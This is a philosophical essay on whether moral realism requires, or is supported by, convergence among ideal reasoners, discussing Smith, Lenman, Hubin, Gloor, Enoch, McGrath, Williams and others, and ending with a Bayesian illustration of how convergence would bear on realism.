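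The first of Smith's two arguments for the requirement was that people can disagree about what reasons there are. If reasons were relative, Tom would be talking about reasons-for-Tom and Rosa about reasons-for-Rosa, and they wouldn't contradict each other. Sobel replied that they could both be talking about Tom's reasons. These might depend on what Tom would want after proper deliberation, and other people can be right or wrong about that, just as they can about the effects of red wine on the body. He admitted that this probably wouldn't vindicate reasons that apply to all rational agents as such. For morality, that is a large admission, since Tom and Rosa don't think their argument about punishment is about what Tom would want.

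The second argument was that arbitrary desires have no normative significance. Sobel is more convincing here. A liking for chocolate is arbitrary in the relevant sense, because someone could be fully rational without it, but it still gives the person who has it a reason to eat chocolate.

Smith has since accepted that reasons outside morality depend on arbitrary desires. He now thinks this is a good thing, because it leaves people free to decide how to live. In his view, only moral reasons have to apply to everyone, whatever they want.

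Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argued that morality doesn't need such a guarantee either. It is rationally arbitrary that Romeo loves Juliet, or that he likes girls at all. Pointing this out to him wouldn't make him love her any less, and Lenman sees no reason why it should. Moral commitments differ from tastes in how far they extend. Lenman wouldn't care if a medicine made him lose his taste for Coca-Cola, but he would care a great deal if it made him willing to betray his friends, because by his present standards he would have become contemptible. Gibbard drew the same contrast between disliking spinach and opposing cruelty. People can oppose cruelty even in places where nobody minds it, although they might not have opposed it if they had grown up differently.

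Smith had earlier objected that a similar suggestion leaves a feeling of arbitrariness. In this world I dislike the person I would have been in another, where I would dislike the person I am here. Each attitude looks peculiar next to the other. He thought that if moral requirements weren't requirements of reason, "He is malignant!" would be no more of a charge than "He is from Berlin!" Lenman answered that any outlook seems strange from a distant enough perspective, and that "He is from Berlin" can be an effective charge if the listener dislikes Berliners. "He is malignant" also works only on listeners who care about malice. Most people do, and they can defend their concern for justice by appealing to other things they value. This won't persuade every conceivable rational being, but it may not need to.

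Lenman's main example is the daleks, aliens in the television series *Doctor Who* who want to conquer new territory and exterminate everyone who isn't a dalek. They are brilliant logicians and chess players, and it is hard to find a mistake in their reasoning. Smith had argued that if two people disagree about what is right, at least one must be wrong, and we can therefore fault that person on rational grounds. But people would disagree with daleks about extermination even if no amount of reasoning could change the daleks' minds. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock without expecting argument to settle it.

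Smith wrote that it makes sense to keep looking for reasons as long as we can imagine a rational creature to whom we can't justify our moral beliefs. This describes moral philosophy well, but it doesn't follow that the beliefs are worthless if the search fails.

Lenman also argues, more boldly, that convergence was never part of the idea of morality. His reason is that people who became convinced that reason doesn't require anyone to be moral would still punish murderers and prefer just governments to unjust ones, so the practice that replaced morality would look exactly like it. He is probably right about what people would do, but what they go on doing isn't a reliable guide to what they used to claim. Many people who have lost their faith still celebrate Christmas, and this doesn't show that Christianity was never about God.

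### Why expect ideal reasoners to agree?

Even if Smith is right that moral truth requires convergence, he could be wrong that ideal reasoners would converge. In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) found nothing in Smith's description of ideal reasoning that would make them converge.

Correcting people's beliefs will help them agree to some extent, and Hubin thinks it can even change what they want for its own sake. Someone who learns that his dangerous hobbies frighten his family may try to lose interest in those hobbies. But he does this because he wants to spare his family, and the same information would not motivate someone who lacked that desire.

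Smith's account therefore depends mostly on correct deliberation, which for him mainly means making one's desires more coherent and unified. Hubin doubts that this always improves them. Someone might want to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Her desires would be more unified if she wanted all the berries and neither of the citrus fruits, but it's hard to say what mistake she is making now.

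Making people's desires more systematic may lead them to agree if their desires are similar enough to begin with. Two people who care only about their own friends might see no relevant difference between friends and strangers, and both come to care about everyone. Agreement seems much less likely if one person wants others to flourish for its own sake and the other wants them to suffer and die. Each could make their desires as systematic as possible and they would still disagree as much as before.

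Deliberation could also make people disagree more. Two people who differ slightly about income tax might look for the principles behind their views and end up as a radical egalitarian and a defender of laissez-faire. Hubin adds that one person's desires might have two equally good systematic versions, just as several theories can fit the same observations. If so, only accidents of her psychology could settle what her ideal self would want. Path dependence caused the same problem for relativists, and it is at least as bad for Smith, who needs every possible agent to reach the same endpoint.

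Hubin also doubts that human beings would all agree, but he points out that even complete human agreement wouldn't help Smith much, because it might come from similar starting desires or a natural tendency to seek consensus. Smith's own example of the pleasure-lovers shows why agreement of this kind isn't enough.

Smith thought agreement would come from argument, because people revise their beliefs about what is desirable when they hear good arguments, and a coherent person's desires follow those beliefs. As religion lost influence and people got better at critical thinking, he expected these beliefs to converge, and people's desires along with them. The history of moral argument also encouraged him. On his account, ideal reasoners can argue about moral questions directly as well as make their desires coherent, but this reliance on moral argument is also where his theory failed.

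### Shinger and Shcanlon

People who argue about moral questions in this way are looking for a reflective equilibrium, and Smith now accepts Kelly and McGrath's point that the results are only as credible as the judgements people start from. He illustrates the problem with two excellent but imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, playfully named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises carefully, rejects them on grounds he considers satisfactory, and reaches an equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist (roughly, someone who thinks people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject). Their desires differ as a result.

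Suppose two people reason carefully and still disagree about what to want. If both are ideal reasoners, then ideal reasoners don't converge, and on Smith's 1994 theory nothing they disagree about is desirable. To avoid this result, Smith has to say that at least one of them made a mistake, perhaps by arguing from premises that weren't credible. But he can't give the obvious account of credible premises, that they are the ones that lead, through careful reflection, to knowledge of what is desirable, because he explains what is desirable in terms of what ideal reasoners want. He would need to know the moral facts to identify the ideal reasoners, but he can't know those facts until he has identified the reasoners.

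A robust realist avoids this circle, because whether Shinger or Shcanlon is right doesn't depend on which of them counts as an ideal reasoner.

Smith saw the difficulty in 1994 and tried to avoid it by saying that the people who go wrong are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now says that he never managed to explain either one without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. For example, Shcanlon may think Shinger is arrogant to dismiss a premise that Shcanlon finds obvious, and Shinger can say the same about him.

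Smith concludes that his attempt to show that anything is desirable "is a failure". He still believes that ordinary morality presupposes reasons that apply to everyone regardless of what they want, and on his 1994 account such reasons exist only if all possible ideal reasoners converge. If there is no good argument that they would, this suggests that ordinary morality rests on a mistake. He says it is no surprise that some readers of his book became error theorists. The story of Shinger and Shcanlon doesn't rule out agreement among ideal reasoners, but Smith had no grounds for predicting it because he had no independent way to say who the ideal reasoners were.

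### Deriving agreement from agency

Smith's new argument starts from the idea that we can each know, by reflection alone, that we exist and are agents, rather than from anybody's moral opinions. An agent has desires and acts on beliefs about how to satisfy them.

Some kinds of thing come with their own standard for what makes a good example. A parasite lives off its host, so a good parasite does this successfully, whatever anyone thinks of parasites. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson and applies it to agents. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so in different circumstances.

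Smith argues that if an agent's reasons depended only on his own coherent desires, even an ideal agent's success would be fragile. What he wants now may conflict with what he will want in ten years, so he might have most reason to sabotage his future self. Other agents' desires may also conflict with his, and then he will succeed only if he can dominate them or keep out of their reach.

Smith therefore gives ideal agents two further desires. They want everyone to have the ability to learn how to get what they want and to get it. They also want not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities, unless that person is interfering with others. If ideal agents live among others like themselves, each can count on the rest and on his own future self. If one stopped wanting to leave the others alone, he would still have a reason to leave them alone, and he could use self-control to act on it.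 Agents like these do what they have most reason to do much more securely, and Smith thinks this makes his account of reasons better than its rival.

All possible ideal agents would then agree on helping and not interfering, because wanting these things is part of being ideal. Beyond that, they could want anything.

This argument avoids the circularity because the standard for ideal agents no longer depends on moral conclusions. But it comes close to what Hubin had called too easy a trick, guaranteeing convergence by writing the right desires into the definition of a rational agent. Smith defends the two desires by saying that they make ideal agents more robust, but other changes would also make them more robust. An agent who wanted only things that nobody could take away from him would be even more secure, and presumably nobody thinks this shows what people have reason to want. Smith could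 reply that such an account explains too little about agents, but he would then need a standard other than robustness to identify what it leaves out.

It's also unclear why being a bad example of an agent should worry anyone. A tapeworm that took pity on its host would be a bad parasite. A dalek might accept that it is a bad agent by Smith's standard and keep killing anyway. Smith would say that the dalek is open to reasoned criticism, but the dalek could ask why it should care about such criticism, and the comparison with parasites doesn't provide a reason.

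Even if the argument succeeds, it won't settle what Tom and Rosa disagree about. Locking up a burglar interferes with him, but the condition on the second desire may allow it because he was interfering with other people. That doesn't settle whether his suffering is good in itself. Smith admits that the reasons to help and not to interfere are vague in content and weight. He suggests that people could make them more precise by agreeing on social rules, or by reflecting further, starting from these two reasons instead of their existing moral opinions. He thinks the argument favours a deontological theory, which is closer to Scanlon's view than to Singer's. But he doesn't show here that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one, and leaves that for later work.

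### A test that only experts have to pass

Lukas Gloor's version of the idea requires much less agreement. He would accept a naturalist form of moral realism if there were a "One Compelling Axiology", a complete account of what is good for someone combined with a complete account of what it means to do good for others from an impartial point of view. It would have to settle which beings count and whether it is good to create new ones. He doesn't require convergence among all possible agents or claim that everyone has a reason to be moral.

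Gloor's test for such an account is whether philosophically inclined people would agree on it after reflecting under ideal conditions. They would have to think the question was precise enough to answer, and nearly all of them would have to give the same, highly specific answer. He imagines giving them the best library in the world, revived versions of the great moral philosophers, a superintelligent AI that answers their questions, as much time as they need, and some way to stop charismatic people from having too much influence on the rest.

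Daleks don't undermine this view, because they have no interest in doing good for others. Shinger and Shcanlon don't make it circular either, because Gloor can count both as experts without deciding who is right. If they still disagree, the account fails the test. He expects it would fail, because several theories of well-being and impartiality are coherent and appeal strongly to some people.

One of Gloor's three objections to resting realism on such a test is that "ideal conditions" and "philosophically sophisticated" are vague, and small changes to either might change the result. He answers that convergence might be so strong that the details wouldn't matter, and that realism would be true at least in that case. This is a good answer, because it makes the definition require that the endpoint stay the same when the process changes. Armstrong's story of his own transformation failed that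 sort of test.

Another objection is that the experts might agree only because they happen to share subjective values. Gloor replies that unless there are moral facts that nobody can express in other terms, every answer in philosophy will depend in some way on how we reason. Agreement would still show that we can learn something by reflecting, and that everyone who reflects will reach the same conclusions. This would matter enormously to anybody who wants to do good. But as a defence of realism, the reply largely amounts to accepting the objection. If all the experts were pleasure-lovers of the kind Smith imagined, they could pass Gloor's test, but Smith would call their agreement an accident.

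The last objection is that people's sense of what is self-evident changes over time, so reasoners born in the 17th century might reach different conclusions. Gloor answers that he uses "morality" to mean something that involves a kind of impartiality, and that people who didn't take an impartial stance were answering a different question. He adds that Jeremy Bentham, who did take one, supported equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Gloor can define morality this way, but doing so makes agreement easier to reach. Somebody who thinks morality is mainly about loyalty would learn from that agreement only what other people think about impartiality.

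Gloor also asks what it could mean for a moral claim to be true if all of us might be wrong about it even under the best conditions. That is a reason to accept that moral truth consists in what ideal reasoners would agree on. But he has also written that if morality were part of the world outside our minds, this would cause ideal reasoners to agree. If moral facts cause the agreement, they can't also consist in it, so in that case his test could at most provide evidence of them.

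### Why should ideal reasoners have authority?

Smith and Gloor both let idealised people overrule actual ones. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what could justify this if there are no independent facts for the idealised people to discover. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, improving people's reasoning makes sense if they are trying to find out what is valuable. If their responses determine what is valuable, it is unclear why we shouldn't just use the responses they already have.

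Enoch thinks a theory that appeals to idealised responses needs some rationale beyond the plausibility of its results. He grants that idealising might make the results more plausible, but philosophers could adjust any number of theories to give the right results. He is more lenient towards those who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

Sobel has a better answer. A careful ice cream test would have people cleanse their palates between flavours and would vary the order, so that they knew what each flavour was really like. Someone can design this test without thinking that there is already a correct favourite. People similarly need information to know what the things they desire are really like. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense she doesn't want the marriage she would actually get, because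 she wants one she has falsely imagined. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer works well for the question he applies it to, which is what is good for a particular person. He sees a difficulty even there, because nobody can know exactly what all their options would be like. Someone who had tried many first kisses could no longer experience one as a first kiss. His answer gives much less support to the constitutive claim. With full information, Rosa could learn what prison is like for a burglar, but this would give her no reason to make her desires more unified or to bring them into line with everyone else's. The people in the ice cream test don't have to agree. So this rationale doesn't support the requirement that was supposed to turn facts about desires into moral facts.

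Lenman raises the more alarming possibility that if people and daleks all converge on one set of values, we might be the ones who end up very far from where we began. He compares this to finding moral commandments written in the sky that tell us to behave like daleks. He thinks we would lose interest in the commandments, and that if ideal reasoners all favoured extermination, we would say "so much the worse for the categorical requirements of reason". Smith's new argument rules this out, since his ideal agents want not to interfere with others, but his 1994 theory didn't. That theory counted a shared desire as moral only if it was for something like people's flourishing or equal respect. If ideal reasoners had all favoured extermination, it wouldn't have been morally right, but it would still have been desirable, and everyone would have had a reason to pursue it.

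### Is this moral realism?

The constitutive claim makes moral truth depend on what ideal reasoners would want. Moral truths would then not be "stance independent", which is a requirement for realism in the forum post *debate morality is objective*. Smith nevertheless calls his view a version of moral realism.

Smith has a case. Suppose that every possible ideal reasoner would oppose cruelty. Cruelty would then be wrong in every possible world, whatever people's culture or upbringing, and even if every actual person approved of it. We couldn't object by asking whether cruelty would be fine if ideal reasoners had favoured it, because they couldn't have favoured it, just as seven couldn't have been even. A robust realist could accept all the same moral claims with the same confidence, and would disagree with Smith only about what makes them true.

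Many realists care about that disagreement. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) points out that self-identified realists have wanted more than true moral claims, and discusses an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street. Her complaint is that if two communities use the word "good" for different properties, no standard independent of both communities' attitudes determines whose use is better. If all possible ideal reasoners converged, there would at least be a standard that didn't favour either community, since both would accept it after ideal reflection. But it would still consist of attitudes, so it wouldn't be what Street's opponents were looking for. Gloor's test doesn't provide even a neutral standard, because the experts of another species might agree among themselves on a different axiology, and the test wouldn't determine which species was right.

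On the definition used here, the constitutive claim is therefore a rival to moral realism, even when it implies moral truths that hold for everyone. The name "moral realism" fits Smith's 1994 theory better than Gloor's, because Smith required agreement that no accident of birth or biology could explain. But he couldn't show that ideal reasoners would reach that kind of agreement.

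## Must a moral realist expect convergence?

If moral truth consisted in what ideal reasoners agreed on, there would be no moral truth unless they agreed. Moral realism doesn't seem to require such agreement, because it holds that moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks. Yet many philosophers assume that it does. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Patrick Hassan calls this assumption the Convergence Thesis. According to the thesis, realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among rational people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts and were willing to change their minds.

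Hassan names thirteen philosophers who have accepted the thesis, including J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are any moral facts, and Smith and Parfit, who defended moral truth. Opponents of realism look for disagreements that no amount of reflection would remove, while realists who accept the thesis try to explain the same disagreements away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), these realists say people disagree because they are wrong about non-moral facts, resist views that make their own behaviour look bad, or haven't reflected enough. Parfit added that secular moral reasoning was still young, so it was too early to give up hope of agreement.

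Realists who accept the convergence thesis make their view depend on claims about human psychology that may be false. Rachel Rupprecht calls them convergentists in *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*. She discusses a realist who says that people in a moral dispute really share the same values, and objects that this commits realism to a convergence in values that doesn't exist.

In *Moral Realism without Convergence*, McGrath (2010) argues that there is no reason to think informed and rational people would agree if moral realism were true. She also argues that the only convergence claims realists have to accept are trivial.

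### From independent facts to agreement

The definition of moral realism doesn't mention agreement, so any argument from realism to convergence needs a further premise. It would be enough to assume that moral truths are self-evident, so that nobody could understand one without accepting it. Real moral disagreement would then be impossible. This premise is much too strong, as Enoch (2008) shows in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*. The ancient Greeks who approved of slavery presumably understood the question, so a realist who accepted the premise would have to conclude that there is no objective truth about slavery, whatever ideal reasoners would think. Enoch believes that realists can reject the premise, though they then need another account of how people know moral truths.

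A more plausible premise is that people can find out what is right. The philosopher David Wiggins proposed that a truth will "command convergence" under favourable circumstances. Few realists want to deny that moral facts are accessible. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, thinks a realism with inaccessible moral facts would be coherent but have "about zero appeal".

However, a fact can be accessible to some people without being accessible to everyone. Suppose that nobody deserves to suffer, and that Vera knows this because something in her character or upbringing lets her judge suffering correctly. Rosa reasons just as well and has the same information, but she lacks this ability and never learns that nobody deserves to suffer. The argument from accessibility to convergence therefore needs a further premise, that information and good reasoning are enough for anyone to discover any moral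 truth. Realists can reject this premise and claim only that people can know some moral facts in good conditions.

William Tolhurst argued that merely possible disagreements might undermine all moral beliefs. He thought that realists could best answer him by positing a special ability to detect moral truth, but that they would then have to explain that ability. Colour vision is a helpful comparison, because some people can't distinguish red from green however well they reason. But a colour-blind person can measure the wavelengths and confirm that other people see a real difference. Rosa has no such way to check Vera's alleged ability, and she may believe that she has a special ability herself.

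Some convergence claims are true whatever anyone's abilities are. For example, people who know every fact, including every moral fact, agree about morality. Realists have to accept this, but it is trivial, because if Vera and Rosa still disagreed, at least one of them would not know every fact. The claim becomes substantial if "every fact" covers only non-moral facts, but then realism alone gives no reason to believe it. In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis excludes the truth of the disputed belief from the information that ideal disputants must have. He points out that including it would rule out persistent disagreement by definition.

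Davis argues that even anti-realists can separate moral truth from agreement. On the anti-realist views he defends, moral claims can be true or false, and not just relative to a person or culture, but their truth depends partly on human responses or practices. He argues that two people could disagree under ideal conditions and at least one would still be mistaken. This is harder to accept than the realist's version, because a realist can say that the mistaken person has missed a fact, while on Davis's account it is unclear what they have missed. Crispin Wright once defended a view similar to Davis's and later abandoned it.

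The amount of disagreement matters too. Enoch points out that realism requires only some independent moral truths, so it could survive if many moral questions had no objective answer. Hassan notes that a single unresolvable dispute about whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity would hardly undermine realism. Some realists say that the most stubborn disputes are about questions with no determinate answer. But if that were so, competent people would probably notice and stop holding confident opinions about those questions, and in fact they hold very confident ones.

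### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Agents who have strange values but make no obvious mistake illustrate the case against expecting convergence. Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anybody else. But he never minds Tuesday's pain in advance, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. We can suppose he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt and knows he will regret the choice.

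Parfit thought the man was irrational. Sharon Street disagreed in a 2009 article, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She called such people ideally coherent eccentrics and argued that what matters to them depends on their own values, however odd they look to us.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes two ways Street interprets the example. On the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. Before Tuesday he plans the agony, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plan. It is almost as if another person took over his body once a week, which makes it hard to say whether he is irrational or is treating someone else badly.

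On the second interpretation, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Perhaps because of some peculiar evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. He seems much less irrational than Parfit's man.

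Chappell objects that Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays as he does on other days, so he may only be avoiding suffering, as most people do. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, and he would believe it was Wednesday so that his usual detachment couldn't help him. The Wednesday session would make him suffer moderately. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he is as hard to understand as Parfit's man.

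Chappell is right that Indy's calm made Street's defence look easier than it was. But the test doesn't identify a mistake that Street would have to recognise. Someone who chooses the Tuesday session needn't contradict himself or believe anything false about the machine. Chappell relies on the intuition that the choice is still irrational. Street could reply that this intuition only reflects how much the rest of us care about our future Tuesdays.

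Realists can respond to this example in two ways. They can say that anyone indifferent to future Tuesdays reasons badly, however coherent and well informed he is. That protects convergence, but partly by building the right answer into the definition of good reasoning. Or they can allow that he reasons ideally and is still wrong, in which case coherence and information don't guarantee that anyone finds the truth. A population of such people could reflect at length, agree that it was fine to schedule agony for Tuesdays, and all be mistaken.

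But the planet is a weaker example than robust realists might like, because other possible ideal reasoners do care about Tuesdays and so hold the true values. If every coherent set of values has some possible holder, someone could always hold the true set, if only by luck. Robust realists would do better to say that ideal reflection might not enable anyone to tell that those values were true.

### Truth beyond everyone's reach

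This brings back Gloor's question of what it could mean for a moral claim to be true if everyone might be wrong about it even in ideal conditions. A realist can reply that some ordinary facts are impossible to discover without being mysterious. For example, Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, and presumably no surviving evidence could show which.

Gloor could reply that somebody could have counted Caesar's hairs, so we know what finding out would have involved. It is much harder to say what would settle whether Rosa is right about punishment once she and Vera have considered every fact and argument. Saying that one of them would have to see the moral truth doesn't explain how she would do it. So the comparison with Caesar shows that a claim can be true even if our evidence can't establish it, but it doesn't show that moral claims can be true in this way.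 Gloor also asks why anyone should care about a moral standard that has no connection to what they would want after reflection. Robust realists can answer that they care about being right, not just about being satisfied with their conclusions. Vera probably feels this way when she worries that she may have judged someone unfairly.

Undiscoverable moral facts are a particular problem for people who think that moral facts always give everyone reasons to act. Smith has withdrawn his 1994 argument that ideal reasoners would agree, but he still explains reasons by what ideal agents would want. On such an account, if no ideal agent would want to avoid cruelty, nobody has a reason to avoid it. Cruelty then wouldn't be wrong, because everyone always has a reason to avoid what is wrong. So there can't be a moral fact that all ideal agents would miss.

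A robust realist has two possible replies. The first is that reasons, like moral facts, are independent of ideal agents. Parfit's man would then have a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday, even though no amount of reflection would make him care about it. The second is to accept Smith's account of reasons and give up the link between reasons and morality. An act could then be wrong without anyone having a reason to avoid it, which makes wrongness seem much less important. The first reply is more attractive for a realist, but critics such as Street would deny that such reasons exist.

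### Talking about the same thing

If Vera and Rosa never converge, a realist who thinks one of them is wrong has to explain how both can be using "deserve" to refer to the same property.

In 1952, R. M. Hare imagined groups of people who all use "good" to commend things but apply it to very different people and actions. On some theories of meaning, we should interpret a word so that most of what its users say is true, so "good" would stand for a different property in each group. Hare thought the groups would still have a real moral disagreement, and he concluded that moral words mainly express something like commands, not beliefs about a property. Realists who agree that the disagreement is real need to explain how the groups could all be talking about the same property. If ideal reflection would eventually lead everyone to apply "good" in the same way, that agreement could explain it. If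 not, realists need another explanation.

The realist Richard Boyd offers a different theory, in which what a word refers to depends on what causes people to use it. People used the word "water" to refer to H2O long before they knew any chemistry, because H2O was what they were dealing with. They could still refer to it while having many false beliefs about it. If some property similarly influences how people use "good", they can all refer to that property even if they make serious mistakes about what is good.

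Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this idea by imagining a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "right" as we do when they decide how to act, and they are generally motivated to do what they call right. But the property that influences how people use the word is maximising happiness on Earth and following certain duties on Twin Earth. On Boyd's theory, the two groups aren't contradicting each other when one calls an action right and the other calls it wrong, but to most readers this looks like a real disagreement.

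Realists have responded with other theories of reference. Perhaps a word means "right" because of its role in deciding what to do, or perhaps some properties are so much more natural than others that words refer to them even when people use the words differently. Either theory would seem ad hoc if it applied only to moral words. In *Normative realism*, Laura and François Schroeter focus on Boyd's account and ways to develop it, and conclude that explaining shared reference without convergence is harder than many realists suppose.

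Realists could also say that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree about which property "right" should stand for. But if the two groups also use "should" differently, the same problem arises again. Or the conflict might lie in what the two groups want. Realists can accept this, since people with opposing moral beliefs usually have opposing desires too, but then realism doesn't explain the disagreement.

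The problem seems less serious for Vera and Rosa than for people on two different planets. Vera and Rosa learned the word "deserve" from the same community, correct each other's use of it, and intend to talk about whatever other people are talking about. This shared history may be enough for them to mean the same thing by the word, even if they never agree about punishment. Daleks didn't learn their moral words from us, so a realist who thinks moral truth is the same for every possible mind has more to explain than one concerned only with human disputes.

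### Agreeing without caring

Even if everybody discovered the moral truth, they might not act on it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think moral realism makes people more likely to share correct moral beliefs but less likely to be motivated by them. If morality doesn't depend on what people want, it may require things far from anything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view would strike most people as very weird and even alien.

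Internalists about moral judgement believe that anyone who thinks stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat averse to it. Externalists think that someone could sincerely believe stealing is wrong and not be averse to it at all. If externalism is true, everyone might agree that they ought to give away much more money and then keep it. If internalism is true, this belief would move them to give to some extent, so they might prefer not to find out that they ought to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be why people dislike being lectured about their obligation to donate to charity.

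Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily close the gap. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. You might still buy the present. Many people would probably see the person they would become after so much reflection as an undesirable stranger. Explaining the arguments might not help either, if that person needed millions of years to appreciate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

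They think that if morality depends instead on each person's own idealised preferences, what is right would be closer to what people already want, but different people would have little reason to agree. To converge, even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree about which experiences are best, including some that nobody has had yet. If no independent fact made one experience better than another, it would be surprising for them to choose the same one out of so many.

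It's less clear that realism makes shared moral beliefs more likely. That claim is plausible only if people can discover the moral facts, which is the accessibility premise again. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the expectation that the moral truth would seem alien, because people who start from their existing moral judgements will presumably have trouble reaching a view that conflicts with most of them.

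MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that readers who find moral realism a confused idea ask instead whether beings with very different starting points, such as humans and aliens, would converge on the same ethical views in the right conditions, and whether they themselves would endorse the result. This may be a better question for someone planning for the future. But if McGrath is right, the answer could be no even if moral realism is true.

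### What realists lose by not predicting agreement

McGrath's position makes realism much harder to refute, because Vera and Rosa can disagree forever without casting doubt on the existence of moral facts. It also makes realism harder to support, because agreement gives us a reason to prefer realism only if realism leads us to expect more agreement than anti-realism does.

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that a lack of convergence over centuries or millennia would be a reason to doubt that ethics contains objective facts, and that convergence is "by the same token" a reason to believe that it does. Someone who follows McGrath can't simply add Huemer's second claim, because if agreement between Vera and Tom counts in favour of realism, disagreement between them would have to count at least slightly against it.

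Realists who want some support from agreement can add the modest claim that careful people can discover some moral facts. If realism and this claim are both true, we should expect some agreement, although not on every question. Disagreement would count against the two taken together, but a realist could respond by giving up only the claim about discovery.

That response would leave us with little moral knowledge. In a 2008 paper, McGrath herself argued that your belief isn't knowledge if somebody denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. She applied this to hotly contested questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. By this standard, even if Vera is right that nobody deserves to suffer, she doesn't know it as long as she has no more reason to doubt Rosa than to doubt herself.

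Agreement may even be a bad sign. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines two large communities of philosophers that last for centuries or millennia. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the central questions, including how to live, and in the other they never settle anything for long. Helton thinks something seems wrong with the first community, although the agreement itself may not be the fault. Its members might, for example, be closed-minded. This worry is reasonable for real philosophers but weaker for ideal reasoners, since closed-mindedness would presumably count as a fault of reasoning.

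## When would convergence be evidence for independent moral facts?

People can agree because they are right, but also because they are closed-minded or had the same teachers. How strongly their agreement supports their view therefore depends on what explains it. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), made this the test of objectivity. He thought that agreement can need explaining just as disagreement can, and that the explanation of each varies from case to case. Two children who want the same bun disagree, but neither has overlooked anything. If two people disagree about whether there is a chair in front of them in good light, one of them probably has bad eyesight or doesn't know the word.

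Williams argued that scientific investigators can hope to be guided to the same answer by how things are. In ethics, at least at a high level of generality, he saw "no such coherent hope". He allowed that all human beings might come to share an ethical outlook, but thought it would be a mistake to suppose that the way things are had guided them to it. So if everyone came to agree with Tom about punishment, Williams would still want to know what explained the agreement.

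### Guided by how things are

Some philosophers think "because that is how things are" explains nothing, even in science. If we describe the world using all our current beliefs, we can say that grass affects our beliefs about grass, which is true but not illuminating. If we try to think of the world before any description, we have nothing to say about it. Williams answered that we can describe the world using only some of our beliefs, the ones that depend least on our own point of view. He called this description the absolute conception of the world. Investigators very different from us could arrive at it, even if they had no use for a concept like "green".

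The absolute conception should also help to explain how people came to have it. Science does this fairly well, because evolutionary biology and neuroscience help explain how animals like us could understand the world that science describes. To meet the same standard, a realist would need a comparable account of how people detect what wrongdoers deserve.

One realist reply is that facts already guide moral agreement when people use words like "brutal", "coward" and "gratitude". Such words express what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. People who have learned the word "brutal" can usually agree about whether it applies to a new case. If they call a guard brutal and then learn that he never touched the prisoner, they stop calling him that. The facts of the case seem to explain their agreement.

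Williams accepted most of this. He imagined a society whose members all use such concepts and never question them. He thought they could have ethical knowledge, because their judgements would have been different if the facts had been different. But they would know only when their concepts apply, not whether these are the right concepts to live by. A visitor might understand what they mean by "chaste" and still not want to use the word himself. Vera and Rosa could likewise agree that a judge was merciful but disagree about whether mercy matters more than desert.

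Williams also thought that reflection tends to unsettle traditional concepts without giving people new ethical knowledge. Extrapolation consists largely of reflection, so the moral agreement that facts explain best may also be the least likely to survive extrapolation. This makes it harder to rest the evidential claim on thick concepts.

Hilary Putnam objected in his lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* that physics can't define "supply" or "demand", so it can't explain how the two are related. Yet if economists agree that a bad harvest raised the price of bread, they may well agree because it did. A fact can apparently explain agreement without belonging to the absolute conception. Realists may find this encouraging, but they still have to show that moral facts explain agreement better than the alternatives do.

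### How far belief should move

Probability theory makes this comparison more exact. Let R stand for moral realism and C for the convergence of people's values. The probability of realism once you know that values converge is:

P(R | C) = P(C | R) × P(R) / [P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that you give realism a probability of 0.5, and that convergence has a probability of 0.6 if realism is true and 0.1 if it isn't. Then out of 200 possible worlds, 100 would have independent moral facts, and values would converge in 60 of those and in 10 of the other 100. If you learn that values converge, your probability for realism should rise from 0.5 to 60/70, or about 0.86. If you learn that they don't, it should fall to 40/130, or about 0.31.

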